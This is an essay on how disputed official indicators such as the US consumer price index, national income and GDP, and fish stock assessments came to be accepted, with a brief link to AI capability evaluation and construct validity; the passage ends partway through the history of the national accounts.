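# How Contested Official Indicators Became Settled, and What That Suggests for AI Evaluation

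## What makes an official indicator settled

An official indicator is a published number that represents a condition of the world and that people use to make decisions. Examples include the inflation rate, gross domestic product (GDP), which measures the size of an economy, and estimates of fish populations, which governments use to set catch limits. Statistical agencies and scientific bodies compile these numbers on a regular schedule, and laws and contracts refer to them by name. Since 2023, several governments have set up institutes to test what artificial intelligence (AI) models can do, and it is an open question whether their results could be relied on in the same way.

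Governments rely heavily on official indicators. US Social Security benefits will rise by 3.6 percent in 2027 for nearly 72 million people. No official chose that figure, because the law ties the yearly rise to a consumer price index (CPI) that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compiles, according to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Announces 3.6 Percent Benefit Increase for 2027* (2026). European Union governments must keep their yearly deficits within 3 percent of GDP and their debts within 60 percent, according to *Excessive deficit procedure*, a guide from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. *State of the Science–Stock Assessments* (2025), from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), explains that the law requires annual catch limits in US federal waters to be based on the best scientific information available.

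Experts have disputed all of these numbers, and the compilers admit they are imperfect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics writes in *Consumer Price Index*, a chapter of its methods handbook, that the CPI "only approximates" the cost of living. NOAA calls its fish models "only approximations of the complexity of nature". Campaign groups went further in FishSec's *Addressing shortcomings in the current scientific advice* (2025), telling EU and UK governments that there are "fundamental shortcomings" in the catch advice they receive from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), the scientific body for the Northeast Atlantic. Ministers still set quotas from that advice. The puzzle is how so much came to depend on numbers with known faults, and why most of the people affected tolerate it.

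### What the numbers measure

A consumer price index tracks changes in the prices that consumers pay. Each month, staff at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collect prices for a sample of goods and services, divide each price by its earlier value, and average the ratios, giving more weight to the things on which households spend more. The right formula for that average has long been disputed. In April 2017 the main US index stood at 244.524, so a set of purchases that cost $100 in 1982–84 would have cost $244.52. Ideally, the agency would measure how much a household must spend today to live as well as it did in the base period. Nobody can observe that amount directly, and the index leaves out leisure, free goods and the quality of the environment, which all affect the cost of living in the broad sense.

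GDP is the value of everything an economy produces in a quarter or a year, minus the value of the materials and services used up in producing it. Statisticians assemble it from business surveys, tax records and many other sources, so the figure depends a good deal on rules about what counts as production. A stock assessment is a statistical estimate of how many fish are in one population and what share of them boats are catching. It combines survey data on abundance, biological data on growth and reproduction, and catch records. A model then reconstructs the population's past and projects its future under different levels of fishing. NOAA manages more than 500 stocks and can assess about 200 a year. It uses simpler methods for many of the others.

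A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, as opposed to what it tends to do by default. Testers might ask a model to break into a practice computer network, give it the tools a human attacker would have, and count how many steps of the attack it completes. They then use the score to infer something more general, such as the model's skill at hacking.

That inference makes a capability evaluation more like a school examination than like a price survey, and psychologists have thought about examinations for a long time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes one of their simplest tools, the Rasch model, which links the probability *p* of a correct answer to the ability of the person and the difficulty of the question:

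log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of getting it right. If the answers fit the equation, the test gives repeatable scores. But a good fit doesn't show what the test measures. A reading test might reward general knowledge or patience instead. Psychologists call what a test is meant to measure its construct. Construct validity is how well the test measures it. One way to check this is to see whether different tests of the same supposed ability agree. Much of the current argument about AI evaluation is about construct validity and how hard testers should work to bring out a model's best performance.

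### Triggers, and what a dispute does to them

A trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, for what action follows when an indicator crosses a stated level. For example, a country that exceeds the EU deficit limit faces a procedure that can end in fines of billions of euros, according to *The European procedure in the event of an excessive deficit*, from the German statistical office, Destatis. The treaty leaves some room for judgement, since it excuses an excess that is exceptional, temporary and small. In fisheries, the equivalent is the harvest control rule, which turns an estimate of the stock into advice on the catch. ICES recast its advice in that form in 2009 to aim for the largest catch that a stock can sustain, according to *Ices advisory framework 1977-2012*.

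The pension rule is similar, except that the payment changes in proportion to the index. Money published the calculation for 2026. The CPI-W, the index for urban wage earners, was 316.349 in July 2025, 317.306 in August and 318.139 in September, an average of 317.265. That was 2.8 percent above the average of 308.729 for the same months of 2024, so payments rose by 2.8 percent.

Rules that tie consequences to an indicator are appealing partly because the parties can agree on the consequence before anyone knows who will bear it. Once the indicator is published, they can contest only the measurement. A government facing a fine, or a fleet facing a smaller quota, therefore has a strong incentive to attack it, and may well succeed if the method is open to challenge.

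In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, Porter (1996) recounts a fight over a dam on the Kings River in California between the Army Corps of Engineers, which built flood defences, and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation works. Under a presidential directive, the balance of benefits between irrigation and flood control was to decide which agency got the project. The rule didn't settle the dispute because each agency had its own way of calculating benefits, and the two calculations gave contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and local politicians joined in. The open fighting lasted more than a decade.

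### Settled is different from correct

An official indicator is settled when the parties it affects accept its method well enough to act on the number without disputing the method each time. Because this depends on how people behave, a settled indicator can still contain a good deal of error.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics builds the pension index, the CPI-W, from the spending of households that live mainly on clerical or manual wages, about 30 percent of the population. It excludes households in which nobody works, such as those of retirees, although retirees receive most of the money it adjusts. There is a reasonable case that this is the wrong index for pension payments, but it still determines how much they change each year.

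GDP is in a similar position. It does not deduct the wearing out of machines or the depletion of oil fields. Changemakr Asia reported that governments agreed at the United Nations in 2025 to name net domestic product, which does deduct them, as the "conceptually preferred measure of economic growth". The EU still sets its limits on government deficits and debt as ratios to GDP.

American courts apply the same tolerance in fisheries law. The Mississippi-Alabama Sea Grant Legal Program's *Assessing a Fishery's Health* quotes a 2002 ruling that an agency's conclusion "need not be airtight and indisputable". In a 2005 case, another court accepted a limited model whose gaps the agency had filled with other studies. The law requires the best information available, which may be poor. The guide also reports that some fishers distrust the arrangement because, in their experience, giving managers more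 data has led to more restrictions. An assessment can therefore hold up in court while part of the industry still rejects it, so it makes sense to treat settlement as a matter of degree.

Conversely, a new measure may be more accurate than the one in force but still useless for a trigger, because nobody has yet agreed to be bound by it.

### Five marks of a settled indicator

Acceptance is hard to observe directly, but it has five visible signs: (i) a statement of what the indicator is meant to measure, (ii) a written method, (iii) a compiler independent of the parties being judged by it, (iv) scheduled outside review, with known rules for revision, and (v) routine use in law or contracts. The established indicators show all five, though rarely in full.

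Stating what an indicator is meant to measure gives critics something to judge it against. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, uses the cost of living as the standard for defining bias in the CPI. Without such a standard, a complaint that the index runs too high would have no definite meaning.

Written methods can last for decades. The United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025* is the sixth version of a manual that first appeared more than seventy years ago. It keeps the basic framework of the previous edition and adds rules for areas such as digitalisation. In June 2025 the UN Economic and Social Council's *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025) recommended the manual to member states as the international standard. The recommendation isn't binding, so countries that attach penalties to the figures need a binding standard. The EU has its own version of the accounts, and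 its deficit rules use the definitions of deficit and debt in that version.

Independence is the mark that real institutions meet least fully. National governments compile the first version of their own deficit figures and send them to Eurostat twice a year. The safeguard is that Eurostat alone, within the European Commission, controls the method. BLS is part of the same federal government that pays the pensions. NOAA's fisheries service both assesses the stocks and sets the limits, and relies on independent reviewers to check the science. At ICES, scientists with no stake in the matter review the analyses and observers can attend every step, but member governments appoint the scientists on the committee that agrees the final advice. In each case the safeguard is a partial separation between the people who produce the number and those who gain or lose by it.

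Reviews have to be scheduled, or each one looks like a response to an unwelcome result. ICES considers its reference points, the levels against which it judges a stock, valid for at most five to ten years, and it fixes methods at scheduled meetings called benchmark workshops. Rules for revision matter as much as the reviews. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats the CPI-W as final on the day of issue because pensions and contracts depend on it and revisions would be costly for users. If the agency later finds an error, it reissues past figures only when the published twelve-month change falls outside a 90 percent confidence interval around the corrected one. The agency's chained index, which allows for changes in what people buy, goes through three quarterly revisions before it becomes final. A statistician might prefer a revised series like this, but it would not give pension offices a final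 number on the day they need it.

The last mark, routine use, is easy to document. By the Bureau of Labor Statistics' own count, the CPI affects the incomes of more than 108 million Americans through statute alone, of whom over 67 million receive Social Security and over 41 million receive food assistance. But routine use is the weakest evidence of the five, because a legislature can write an indicator into law before anyone has agreed how to calculate it.

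### Two accounts of how numbers gain authority

A 1936 flood control act required the Corps of Engineers to find that a project's benefits exceeded its costs before construction could go ahead, but there was no agreed way of counting either. According to Porter, the requirement gave opponents terms in which to challenge projects. Electricity companies, which resented public dams, and railways, which resented public canals, sent representatives to congressional hearings to criticise the Corps's sampling, traffic forecasts and assumptions about interest rates. They rarely won, but the Corps could no longer defend its figures by appealing to its own judgement and had to spell out its methods. After the Kings River affair, the Bureau of the Budget and later the courts pushed the rival agencies towards uniform rules.

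In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), Porter argues from cases like this one that people demand numbers, and strict rules for making them, when they do not trust the officials or experts in charge. An expert whom everyone trusts can just give an opinion. Rules substitute for that trust because they leave less room for favouritism, and they tend to take hold in professions too weak to resist outside pressure. American accountants in the 1920s and 1930s argued that standard figures often mislead and that investors would do better to rely on professional judgement. Regulators overruled them, fearing a loss of investor confidence. The accountants gave up some of their discretion, and some information was lost as a result. Porter writes in a summary of the book that quantification is "never a matter simply of discovery, but always also of administration".

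The philosopher Hasok Chang starts from a different problem, which he studied in the history of the thermometer. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, one needs a thermometer that is already trustworthy. *How scientists made temperature measurable*, by Granados Mateo, recounts that even the best eighteenth-century thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water, and that the Royal Society appointed a committee in 1776 to resolve the discrepancy. Instruments that matched at freezing and boiling still differed in between. In a table from Chang's book, which appears in the lecture notes for NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a mercury thermometer reads 50°C where an alcohol one reads 44 and a water one 26.

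Henri Victor Regnault, a nineteenth-century French experimenter, avoided needing a trusted thermometer to test other thermometers by testing only for consistency. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other when he varied their construction. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled at different densities agreed to within about 0.3°C. This gave scientists a reason to rely on the air thermometer, though it did not prove it right, and the later theory of heat allowed them to correct it further.

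Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Researchers adopt an imperfect measure because they have to start somewhere, use it to learn more about what they are measuring, and then use that knowledge to improve the measure. The NYU notes compare this to Newton's method for solving equations, which uses each guess to calculate a better one. Newton's method can fail to converge if the first guess is too far off, which suggests that epistemic iteration may also fail if the first measure is too poor.

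On both accounts, an indicator comes into use before experts agree on its method, so a law that adopted one before then is not evidence for either account over the other. The accounts differ on what ends the dispute. On Porter's account, a body with power over the rivals imposes a common rule, usually after outsiders have made discretion too hard to defend, and the number may become settled without becoming more accurate. Chang's account suggests that the results of separate methods begin to agree, and that the idea of what they measure changes along the way.

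It is less clear how far the thermometer can serve as a model for social measurement. Chang and Barwich (2015), in *Sensory Measurements*, argue that all measurement goes through epistemic iteration, including tests of the sense of smell. By contrast, *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* distinguishes temperature, whose meaning scientists could standardise, from quality of life, whose meaning they cannot. The cost of living seems closer to quality of life, as does "skill at hacking" if the term has to cover every kind of target and attacker. Repeated comparison may narrow disagreement about such constructs without ending it, and someone with authority then has to choose a definition.

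## The American cost-of-living index in dispute, 1919–1945

The American consumer price index began as a tool for settling wage disputes. Retail prices rose by about half between 1914 and 1918, according to annual figures in *The Consumers' Price Index* (Lehman, 1949), printed for a committee of Congress. In 1917 the board that settled shipyard pay asked the Bureau of Labor Statistics how much living costs had risen in each shipbuilding district. The bureau tracked little besides the retail prices of food and fuel, so it used $75,000 from President Woodrow Wilson to survey the main shipbuilding centres in a few months. The board used the results to set uniform national wage rates for the shipbuilding trades.

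The National War Labor Board, which arbitrated disputes in other industries, then asked for a survey of the whole country. In 1917–19 the Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded the spending of about 12,000 families in 92 industrial centres to set the weights for an index. The survey included only families in which a white man earned most of the income, and it left out recent immigrants who did not speak English. The bureau first combined its local figures into a national index in June 1919, according to *Index Numbers of the Cost of Living*. According to the bureau's own chronology, it also began publishing separate indexes for 32 cities that year, and it began publishing a national index regularly in 1921.

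After the war, Congress lost interest. The bureau asked for $475,000 in 1919 to continue the work and received $12,000. It therefore went on pricing what families had bought in 1917–19 into the 1930s, by which time many had electricity, used cars and radios.

The old weights became a political problem in March 1933, when Congress cut federal salaries by 15 percent, citing a fall of more than 20 percent in the index since 1928. Federal employees' unions and Ethelbert Stewart, who had run the bureau until recently, objected that the index was out of date. Frances Perkins, the new Secretary of Labor, also had doubts and asked the American Statistical Association to set up a committee to review the bureau's methods. Margaret Hogg, a British academic working for the committee, showed that the old weights gave too much importance to food. In 1935 the bureau reweighted the index, doubled the number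 of foods it priced from 42 to 84, and began weighting cities by population. It also surveyed nearly 14,500 families in 1934–36, this time including Black families, and in 1940 introduced a new index based on their spending.

This first review went smoothly. It found a definite fault, the bureau corrected it, and two of the committee's members, Ewan Clague and Aryness Joy, later held senior posts at the bureau. But the committee had an advantage that the next reviewers lacked, because the pay cut had already gone through and nobody's wages depended on its decision.

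### The Little Steel formula

In April 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt announced a programme to stop wartime inflation that would generally keep wages at their existing level. A new National War Labor Board, with members from the unions, industry and the public, ruled on claims for higher wages. One early claim came from steelworkers at Bethlehem, Republic, Youngstown and Inland, four companies known together as Little Steel. They wanted a rise equal to the increase in living costs since their last contract, in April 1941.

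The board refused, because it believed that wages which automatically followed prices would drive prices higher. It ruled in July 1942 that workers could recover the ground they had lost up to May 1942 and no more. The cost-of-living index had risen by about 15 percent between January 1941 and May 1942, so 15 percent became the limit. The National War Labor Board's *Report to the President on the Wartime Relationship of Wages* (1945) sets out the calculation:

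amount due = 15% of average straight-time hourly earnings in January 1941 − general wage increases since then

"Straight-time" earnings exclude overtime premiums. If a group of workers averaged 80 cents an hour in January 1941, their allowance was 12 cents. If their employer had since raised everyone's pay by 7 cents an hour, the board could award another 5. If he had already given 12 cents or more, the board could award nothing under the formula. Individual merit raises and promotions did not count against the allowance.

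In October 1942 Congress outlawed pay rises that breached the President's wage rules, and in April 1943 an executive order took away the board's power to change the formula. Prices kept rising past 15 percent, and by June 1943 the index was 24 percent above its January 1941 level.

As a trigger, the formula had a serious defect. The board had used the index once to set the ceiling, and later rises in the index did not move it. The board had accepted from the start that it might have to reconsider if prices ran too far ahead of wages, but it never stated a threshold. Unions that wanted a higher ceiling had to prove that the gap was large, and the official index was the main evidence against them. The Office of Price Administration also relied on the index to show that its price controls were working, so the government had two reasons to welcome a low figure. In the First World War, by contrast,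 arbitrators had used the bureau's figures to help wages keep up with prices.

### Measuring prices when goods disappear

The index compared the cost of one fixed list of purchases at two dates:

index = 100 × Σ(*p*<sub>t</sub> × *q*<sub>0</sub>) / Σ(*p*<sub>0</sub> × *q*<sub>0</sub>)

Here *q*<sub>0</sub> is the quantity of each item that families bought in the base period, *p*<sub>0</sub> is its price then and *p*<sub>t</sub> is its price now. The method works well while shops keep selling the same things. In 1942 new cars, refrigerators and sewing machines disappeared from shops, and the bureau had to drop them and give more weight to car repairs and bus fares. It could allow for some hidden price rises. For example, when a box of corn flakes shrank from 8 ounces to 6 at the same price, the bureau recorded a higher price per ounce. It was much harder to allow for a drop in quality, such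 as a shirt that wore out sooner.

Unions had begun collecting their own price data in 1941, and their figures often ran well above the official ones. The bureau responded by sending staff to several of the cities concerned to explain its methods. In Detroit, a new union survey that followed the bureau's techniques found no significant difference from the official figures, according to *Isador Lubin*, a chapter in the bureau's centennial history. This was the closest the episode came to the kind of agreement between instruments that settled disputes over the thermometer. But it was a weak test because both sides were now using the same method, so their agreement could not show whether that method covered everything workers meant by the cost of living.

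Soon after wage control became law, William H. Davis, the chairman of the War Labor Board, wrote to the bureau that the board needed an official index "not open to serious question".

### The reviews of 1943 and 1944

At the bureau's suggestion, Perkins turned to the American Statistical Association again in the spring of 1943. A committee of experts took evidence from unions, employers, consumer groups and government agencies, and tested the bureau's procedures in the field, partly with the bureau's own staff. Frederick Mills, an economist at Columbia University and the private National Bureau of Economic Research, led the committee, and its members included the economist Margaret Reid.

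The Mills committee reported in October 1943 that the index was, within its limits, a "trustworthy measure of changes in the prices paid by consumers". It let stand the official figure, a rise of a little over 23 percent since January 1941, and blamed much of the trouble on people who used the index for purposes it did not suit. The committee said the index did not measure changes in what families spent, because it captured only the effect of prices and missed changes in how people lived, whether chosen or not. It added that tying wages to workers' actual living costs would require separate indexes for particular regions, industries and income levels. This was awkward for the War Labor Board, which was applying a single national average to everyone.

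Roosevelt then suggested a committee that included both sides. Davis chaired it, Horace Horton and George Batt represented industry, and George Meany of the American Federation of Labor (AFL) and R. J. Thomas of the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), the two rival union federations, represented labour. In January 1944 Meany and Thomas issued their own report. They estimated that living costs had risen at least 43.5 percent between January 1941 and December 1943, compared with 23.5 percent in the official index.

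They argued that the bureau's price measurements missed falling quality and the disappearance of cheap goods, which forced people to buy more expensive ones. They also wanted to count expenses outside the index, such as the cost of moving to another city for war work. These are real costs to a family, but they are not changes in the price of a fixed list of goods. Meany told the bureau's acting commissioner, A. Ford Hinrichs, that if the bureau had only a retail price index, labour had "no particular interest" in its record, and that the bureau and labour should work together on something that did measure the cost of living.

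Hinrichs's staff replied that the labour members were "absolutely wrong" to think living costs had risen almost twice as fast as the index. The Mills committee reviewed the new evidence and stood by its report. With the two sides 20 percentage points apart, Davis asked three economists in March 1944 for an independent opinion on all the documents. Wesley Mitchell chaired the group. He came from the National Bureau of Economic Research, as did Mills, the chairman of the earlier committee. The other members were Simon Kuznets, already known for his estimates of national income, and Reid, who had served on the Mills committee and was now reviewing a judgement she had helped to make.

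The Mitchell committee reported in June that the bureau had "done a competent job" in very difficult conditions, but that the index had missed a hidden rise of 3 to 4 percentage points by December 1943, mainly because of falling quality. This correction put the true rise at about 27 percent and accounted for at most a fifth of the gap the unions had claimed. The committee thought many critics had confused the cost of a fixed standard of living with the cost of a higher one. It admitted that it knew of no satisfactory way to measure what people got for their money when goods deteriorated, so its estimate of 3 to 4 points was an informed guess. It explicitly recommended only that the bureau stop calling the index "cost of living".

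Meany had criticized the bureau before the report came out. At its annual conference with union researchers that month, he said that the government had failed to hold down living costs and had decided to hold down the index instead. He said the bureau was "no longer a free agency of statistical research". The one fact he could point to was that Isador Lubin, the bureau's commissioner, had been working in the White House as Roosevelt's statistical assistant since 1941 while keeping his title. No reviewer found that this had affected the figures. Perkins ended the conferences.

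### How the dispute ended

Davis reported to Roosevelt in November 1944 that the cost of living had risen by about 30 percent between January 1941 and September 1944. He started with the official index's rise of 25.5 percent, then added the Mitchell committee's 3 to 4 points and another half a point because the index left out small cities. He also wrote that no substantiated criticism of the bureau's methods had survived. The industry members broadly agreed with him and the labour members dissented.

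The bureau never added the extra points to the index. Davis's committee advised it not to adopt the method behind them, and the bureau mentioned them only in notes to its monthly releases, until January 1947. Policymakers could therefore use a higher figure while the bureau kept calculating the published series the same way.

The concession did not raise anyone's pay. In February 1945 the public members of the War Labor Board accepted that living costs had risen 29.5 percent by October 1944, almost twice the 15 percent in the formula, but still advised against changing it. They justified this by comparing living costs with hourly earnings, which had grown much faster than wage rates. The figures below come from the National War Labor Board, and the pay figures cover manufacturing.

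| Measure | Rise from January 1941 to October 1944 |
|---|---|
| Wage-rate schedules | 19.7% |
| Hourly earnings within the same occupations | 30.0% |
| Hourly earnings, adjusted for moves between industries | 36.7% |
| Weekly earnings, including overtime | 76.3% |
| Living costs, official index plus allowances | 29.5% |
| Living costs, CIO estimate (early 1945) | about 45% |

The public members chose the 36.7 percent figure and concluded that real hourly pay had risen slightly. The unions replied that the board had always controlled wage rates, and that much of the growth in earnings came from night shifts, promotions and faster work that would end with the war. Their complaint seems fair, because the board had insisted for years that it was stabilising rates, and on that measure workers had fallen about 10 points behind. The argument had moved from the price figure, which was now more or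 less agreed, to the wage figure.

Renaming the index took longer. In January 1945 union research directors and the bureau agreed on "Consumer's Price Index for Moderate Income Families in Large Cities", but Perkins rejected it. In a note quoted by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, she told Hinrichs that the critics did not mind the existing name: "They object to its shape and size". She left office at the end of June, and her successor, Lewis Schwellenbach, accepted the new title in July. The method did not change, but the bureau no longer appeared to be measuring everything a family had to pay for.

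### Persuaded or outvoted?

The unions were outvoted on wages, and their members of the War Labor Board dissented in March 1945. The CIO still held to its figure of 45 percent and called the board's use of the index "a brazen misuse of public information".

The record on the index itself is more mixed. In its dissent, the AFL dropped the 43.5 percent that Meany had defended a year earlier and argued from the official 30 percent, which supported a claim for 11 percent more. The CIO also showed that the official figures justified a rise of 10 percent. Using the official figures may have been a tactic, since a claim is harder to refuse when it rests on the other side's number. Either way, both federations were now bargaining from the bureau's figure plus the Mitchell committee's allowance.

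The charge of political bias did not last. *History as Prologue*, the closing chapter of the bureau's centennial history, attributes the unions' attack to their dislike of wage control and notes that no outside review found reason to doubt the bureau's integrity. The bureau is not a neutral source on this, but the unions' later actions support the same conclusion. In 1948 General Motors and the United Auto Workers signed a contract that raised pay by 8 cents an hour immediately and then adjusted it by 1 cent for every 1.14-point change in the index. If prices fell, pay could drop by no more than 4 cents. By the end of 1951, contracts with such clauses covered about 3.5 million workers, and most of these contracts used the consumer price index.

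The index in the 1948 contract still used the spending patterns of 1934–36, and by then the bureau had stopped mentioning the hidden price rises. The biggest change was in the rule attached to the index. Little Steel had used it to hold wages down, whereas the new contracts used it to raise them and limited how far they could fall. The reviews probably helped, because a union could hardly have tied its members' pay to a number it believed the government had rigged. But wage control had ended as well, so we can't tell how much the reviews or the new name achieved on their own. During the 1950s the complaints began to come from business economists, who thought the index included too many luxuries and ignored bargain-hunting.

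## National accounts from rival estimates to a United Nations standard, 1934–1968

The United States had no official figure for the size of its economy when the Great Depression began. Private bodies estimated national income using different definitions. The most thorough series came from Willford King at the National Bureau of Economic Research, according to Kane's *Measures and Motivations* (2012). Many economists questioned it because King counted the use people got from their own homes and durable goods as income. The series also stopped at 1929. In 1932 the Senate asked the Commerce Department for official estimates. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), Senator Robert La Follette, who sponsored the request, believed that more federal spending would help end the slump and needed better data to decide where it should go.

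The U.S. Department of Commerce put Simon Kuznets, an economist at the National Bureau who later sat on the Mitchell committee, "in full charge of the work", according to the acknowledgements in its report *National Income, 1929-32* (1934). In *National Income, 1929-1932* (1934), a summary with revised figures, Kuznets defined national income as the market value of all goods and services produced in a year, minus the materials and equipment used up in producing them. National income fell from $83.0 billion in 1929 to $39.4 billion in 1932, a drop of 53 percent. The income people received fell less, by 40 percent, because many firms paid out more than they earned.

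Part of the fall reflected lower prices. Kuznets adjusted for this with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' cost-of-living index and estimated that purchasing power had fallen by perhaps 25 percent. The weights in that older index were outdated, so its errors carried over into the new indicator.

### What Kuznets warned against

Kuznets's 1934 report to the Senate listed what its total left out. He excluded unpaid work by family members, which he regarded as part of family life rather than the nation's business life, and illegal trades such as bootlegging. He also excluded the benefit people got from living in homes they owned, worth about $2.7 billion in 1930, not counting farmhouses. He wrote that readers interested in everything the nation produced, including "housewives' services", could use his figures "only with some qualifications" (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2017).

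Kuznets also warned about how people would use the number. PRIME's *GDP*, an essay from Policy Research in Macroeconomics, quotes several of these warnings. He cautioned that an exact figure suggests more precision than the thing measured has, and that national income bears on conflicts between social groups, in which an oversimplified argument often works best. He noted that a 30 percent fall in national income does not mean a 30 percent fall in welfare, and that a country with twice the income of another is not necessarily twice "as well off". The Guardian's *The man who invented GDP* quotes his line that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred" from its national income.

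Kuznets thought national income should come as close to measuring welfare as the data allowed. He wanted to count the net benefit that individuals received from production, and he accepted market prices as an imperfect guide to it. Government services were the main problem, because nobody buys them in a market.

### A larger total for the war planners

In January 1942 the White House proposed $56 billion of defence spending for 1943. To estimate how much civilians would have to give up, many analysts subtracted defence spending from national income and compared the results for 1941 and 1943. This left $81 billion for 1941 ($94 billion − $13 billion) and $54 billion for 1943 ($110 billion − $56 billion), so civilian use of goods and services would apparently have to shrink by a third.

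Milton Gilbert, who had taken over the Commerce Department's estimates in 1941, thought this calculation was wrong. The government paid market prices for its weapons, and market prices include business taxes and an allowance for worn-out machinery. National income included neither. Gilbert proposed comparing defence spending with gross national product (GNP), which included both. (GNP covers the output of a country's residents, whereas the later GDP covers output within its borders.) The extra items were relevant to the war, since the government could spend the taxes on it and firms could put off replacing machinery for a few years. In billions of dollars, the department's table for 1941 ran:

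national income 94.7 + business taxes 17.6 + depreciation and depletion 7.0 + other business reserves 1.6 + equipment charged as a running cost 1.8 − revaluation of inventories 3.2 = GNP 119.5

The larger total and the detail behind it both made the war programme look more affordable. Gilbert estimated that 42 percent of the war output planned for 1943 could come from more workers, longer hours and higher productivity, and another 48 percent from cutting private investment and durable goods such as cars. Only about 10 percent would have to come from services, non-durable goods such as food and clothing, and the government's civilian spending. This breakdown, which came from a measure designed for the question, was more useful than one alarming figure obtained by subtraction.

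### Whether a tank is a final product

Any measure of national product must separate final products from inputs. Flour that a baker buys is an input, because its value is already in the price of the bread. Gilbert's rule classified products only by their buyer. Everything individuals or governments bought was final, and so were the buildings and equipment businesses bought. Anything a business used up in production was an input.

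Kuznets objected that much of what government does is also an input. Suppose a bakery pays $5 in tax, raises its prices to cover it, and the government spends the $5 on food inspectors. GNP counts the bread at its full price and then adds the inspectors' pay. Kuznets had tried to avoid this by treating business taxes as the price firms paid for government services and leaving those taxes out. He also complained that under Gilbert's rule government spending raised measured output by definition, whether or not it made anyone better off.

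Kuznets extended the argument to what he called regrettable necessities, things people buy only because modern economic life forces them to, such as travel to work. Armaments were the largest example. In 1937 he described an ideal measure that would "subtract from the present national income totals all expenses on armament", a passage reprinted in Econlib's *Highlight from Diane Coyle’s GDP* (2014). Coyle, an economist who has written a history of GDP, observes that this was out of tune with the times. A wartime president did not want a measure that showed the economy shrinking as it armed.

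In *Treatment of War Output*, Kuznets (1945) took a subtler position, accepting that war production could not be "dismissed as completely irrelevant" to national product. He argued that if the purpose of an economy is to supply consumers, weapons protect future consumption as a flood barrier does, so statisticians should treat them as capital and count only the net addition to the stock each year. Over a full cycle of war and peace, weapons would then add little or nothing to national product, because deductions in peacetime would offset the large additions of the war years.

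To calculate this, he had to decide how fast weapons were used up, and he tried two assumptions. Under the first, he spread all war output evenly over a thirty-year cycle, from 1939 to 1968. Under the second, he wrote off perishable war goods at once and gave most wartime durables a ten-year life. The table shows his results at current prices. The last row adds war output in full to his other figures.

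| Treatment of war output | 1939 ($bn) | 1943 ($bn) | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used up evenly over thirty years | 60.6 | 150.1 | 148% |
| Used up according to type of goods | 71.7 | 133.3 | 86% |
| Counted in full | 72.2 | 168.9 | 134% |

These figures support Gilbert's case more than Kuznets's. To estimate the life of weapons, a statistician using the method would have had to forecast the date of the next world war. Two reasonable guesses produced growth rates of 86 and 148 percent, and the second was higher than the rate from counting everything.

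The two sides debated this in print in 1948, after the department had expanded its figures into a full set of national accounts. Gilbert and his colleagues replied that nobody could separate government services to business from services to individuals, and that Kuznets's approach would replace recorded transactions with large invented ones. They added that a statistician removing regrettable necessities from a long series would need to judge how social and political conditions had changed over the whole period. Kuznets answered that such judgement was unavoidable. He argued that any total meant to be more than a count of transactions depends on an assumption about the economy's purpose, and that a rule based on the buyer only hides that assumption.

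Kuznets seems right about the principle, but he never supplied the rule Gilbert needed, one that different clerks could apply in the same way every year.

### Three routes to the same total

British economists approached the problem through bookkeeping. In 1941 the Treasury's white paper on war finance included accounts by James Meade and Richard Stone. *What's New in the New System of National Accounts* (van de Ven, 2022) calls them the first interconnected national accounts to use double entry, in which each payment appears once for the payer and once for the recipient. According to *Three centuries of macro-economic statistics* (Bos, 2011), Gregory King had already estimated England's income from production, incomes and spending in 1696. Meade and Stone arranged such estimates so that they had to agree.

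A simple hypothetical economy shows why. A farm buys no inputs. It grows grain and sells it to a bakery for 40. The farm pays 30 in wages and keeps 10 as profit. The bakery sells bread to households for 100, pays 45 in wages and keeps 15 as profit. The government taxes households 20 and spends the money on wages for teachers and soldiers. Nobody saves, and there is no foreign trade.

| Method | Farm | Bakery | Government | Total |
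|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production (sales minus purchased inputs) | 40 | 100 − 40 = 60 | 20 | 120 |
| Income (wages plus profits) | 30 + 10 = 40 | 45 + 15 = 60 | 20 | 120 |
| Expenditure (sales to final buyers) | 0 | 100 | 20 | 120 |

The government has no sales, so statisticians value its output at cost. Suppose they estimate profits from tax returns, and the bakery hides 10 of its profit from the tax office. The income total then comes to 110, while a survey of household spending still gives 120. The gap of 10 shows that there is an error, but not which figure to correct.

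The check works only if the estimates come from separate sources, and the first American GNP figures did not. The Commerce Department calculated GNP by adding items to national income, and until 1947 it estimated most consumer spending as whatever was left over, so the spending estimates always added up to GNP.

If the statisticians leave out government services, the production total falls by 20, the income total by the 20 in government wages, and the expenditure total by the 20 that the government spent. All three totals are then 100 and still agree. Comparing them can therefore reveal an error in the data, but it cannot show whether government services belong in the total.

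That choice matters most when the size of government changes. Suppose the government spends 60 the next year on a larger army, which takes workers away from the bakery, and bread sales drop to 70. The economy has grown 8 percent, from 120 to 130, if government services are counted, but shrunk 30 percent, from 100 to 70, if they are not. Kuznets wanted to exclude only some government services, so his figure would fall in between. In the actual accounts for 1941, government purchases were $24.6 billion of the $119.5 billion, and removing them all would have cut GNP by about a fifth.

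### From Washington to the United Nations

Britain and America used the same bookkeeping but different definitions. The British gave more prominence to measures net of depreciation. John Maynard Keynes, who wrote the 1941 white paper, also preferred to value output by what it cost in wages, profits and other payments for resources, because he thought this better showed what could be diverted to the war.

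In September 1944 the statisticians met in Washington to reduce such differences. Stone came from London and George Luxton from Canada, and the other seven participants belonged to Gilbert's unit. Kuznets did not take part. The Government of Canada (1945) described the aim as "a greater degree of comparability" among the three countries' estimates.

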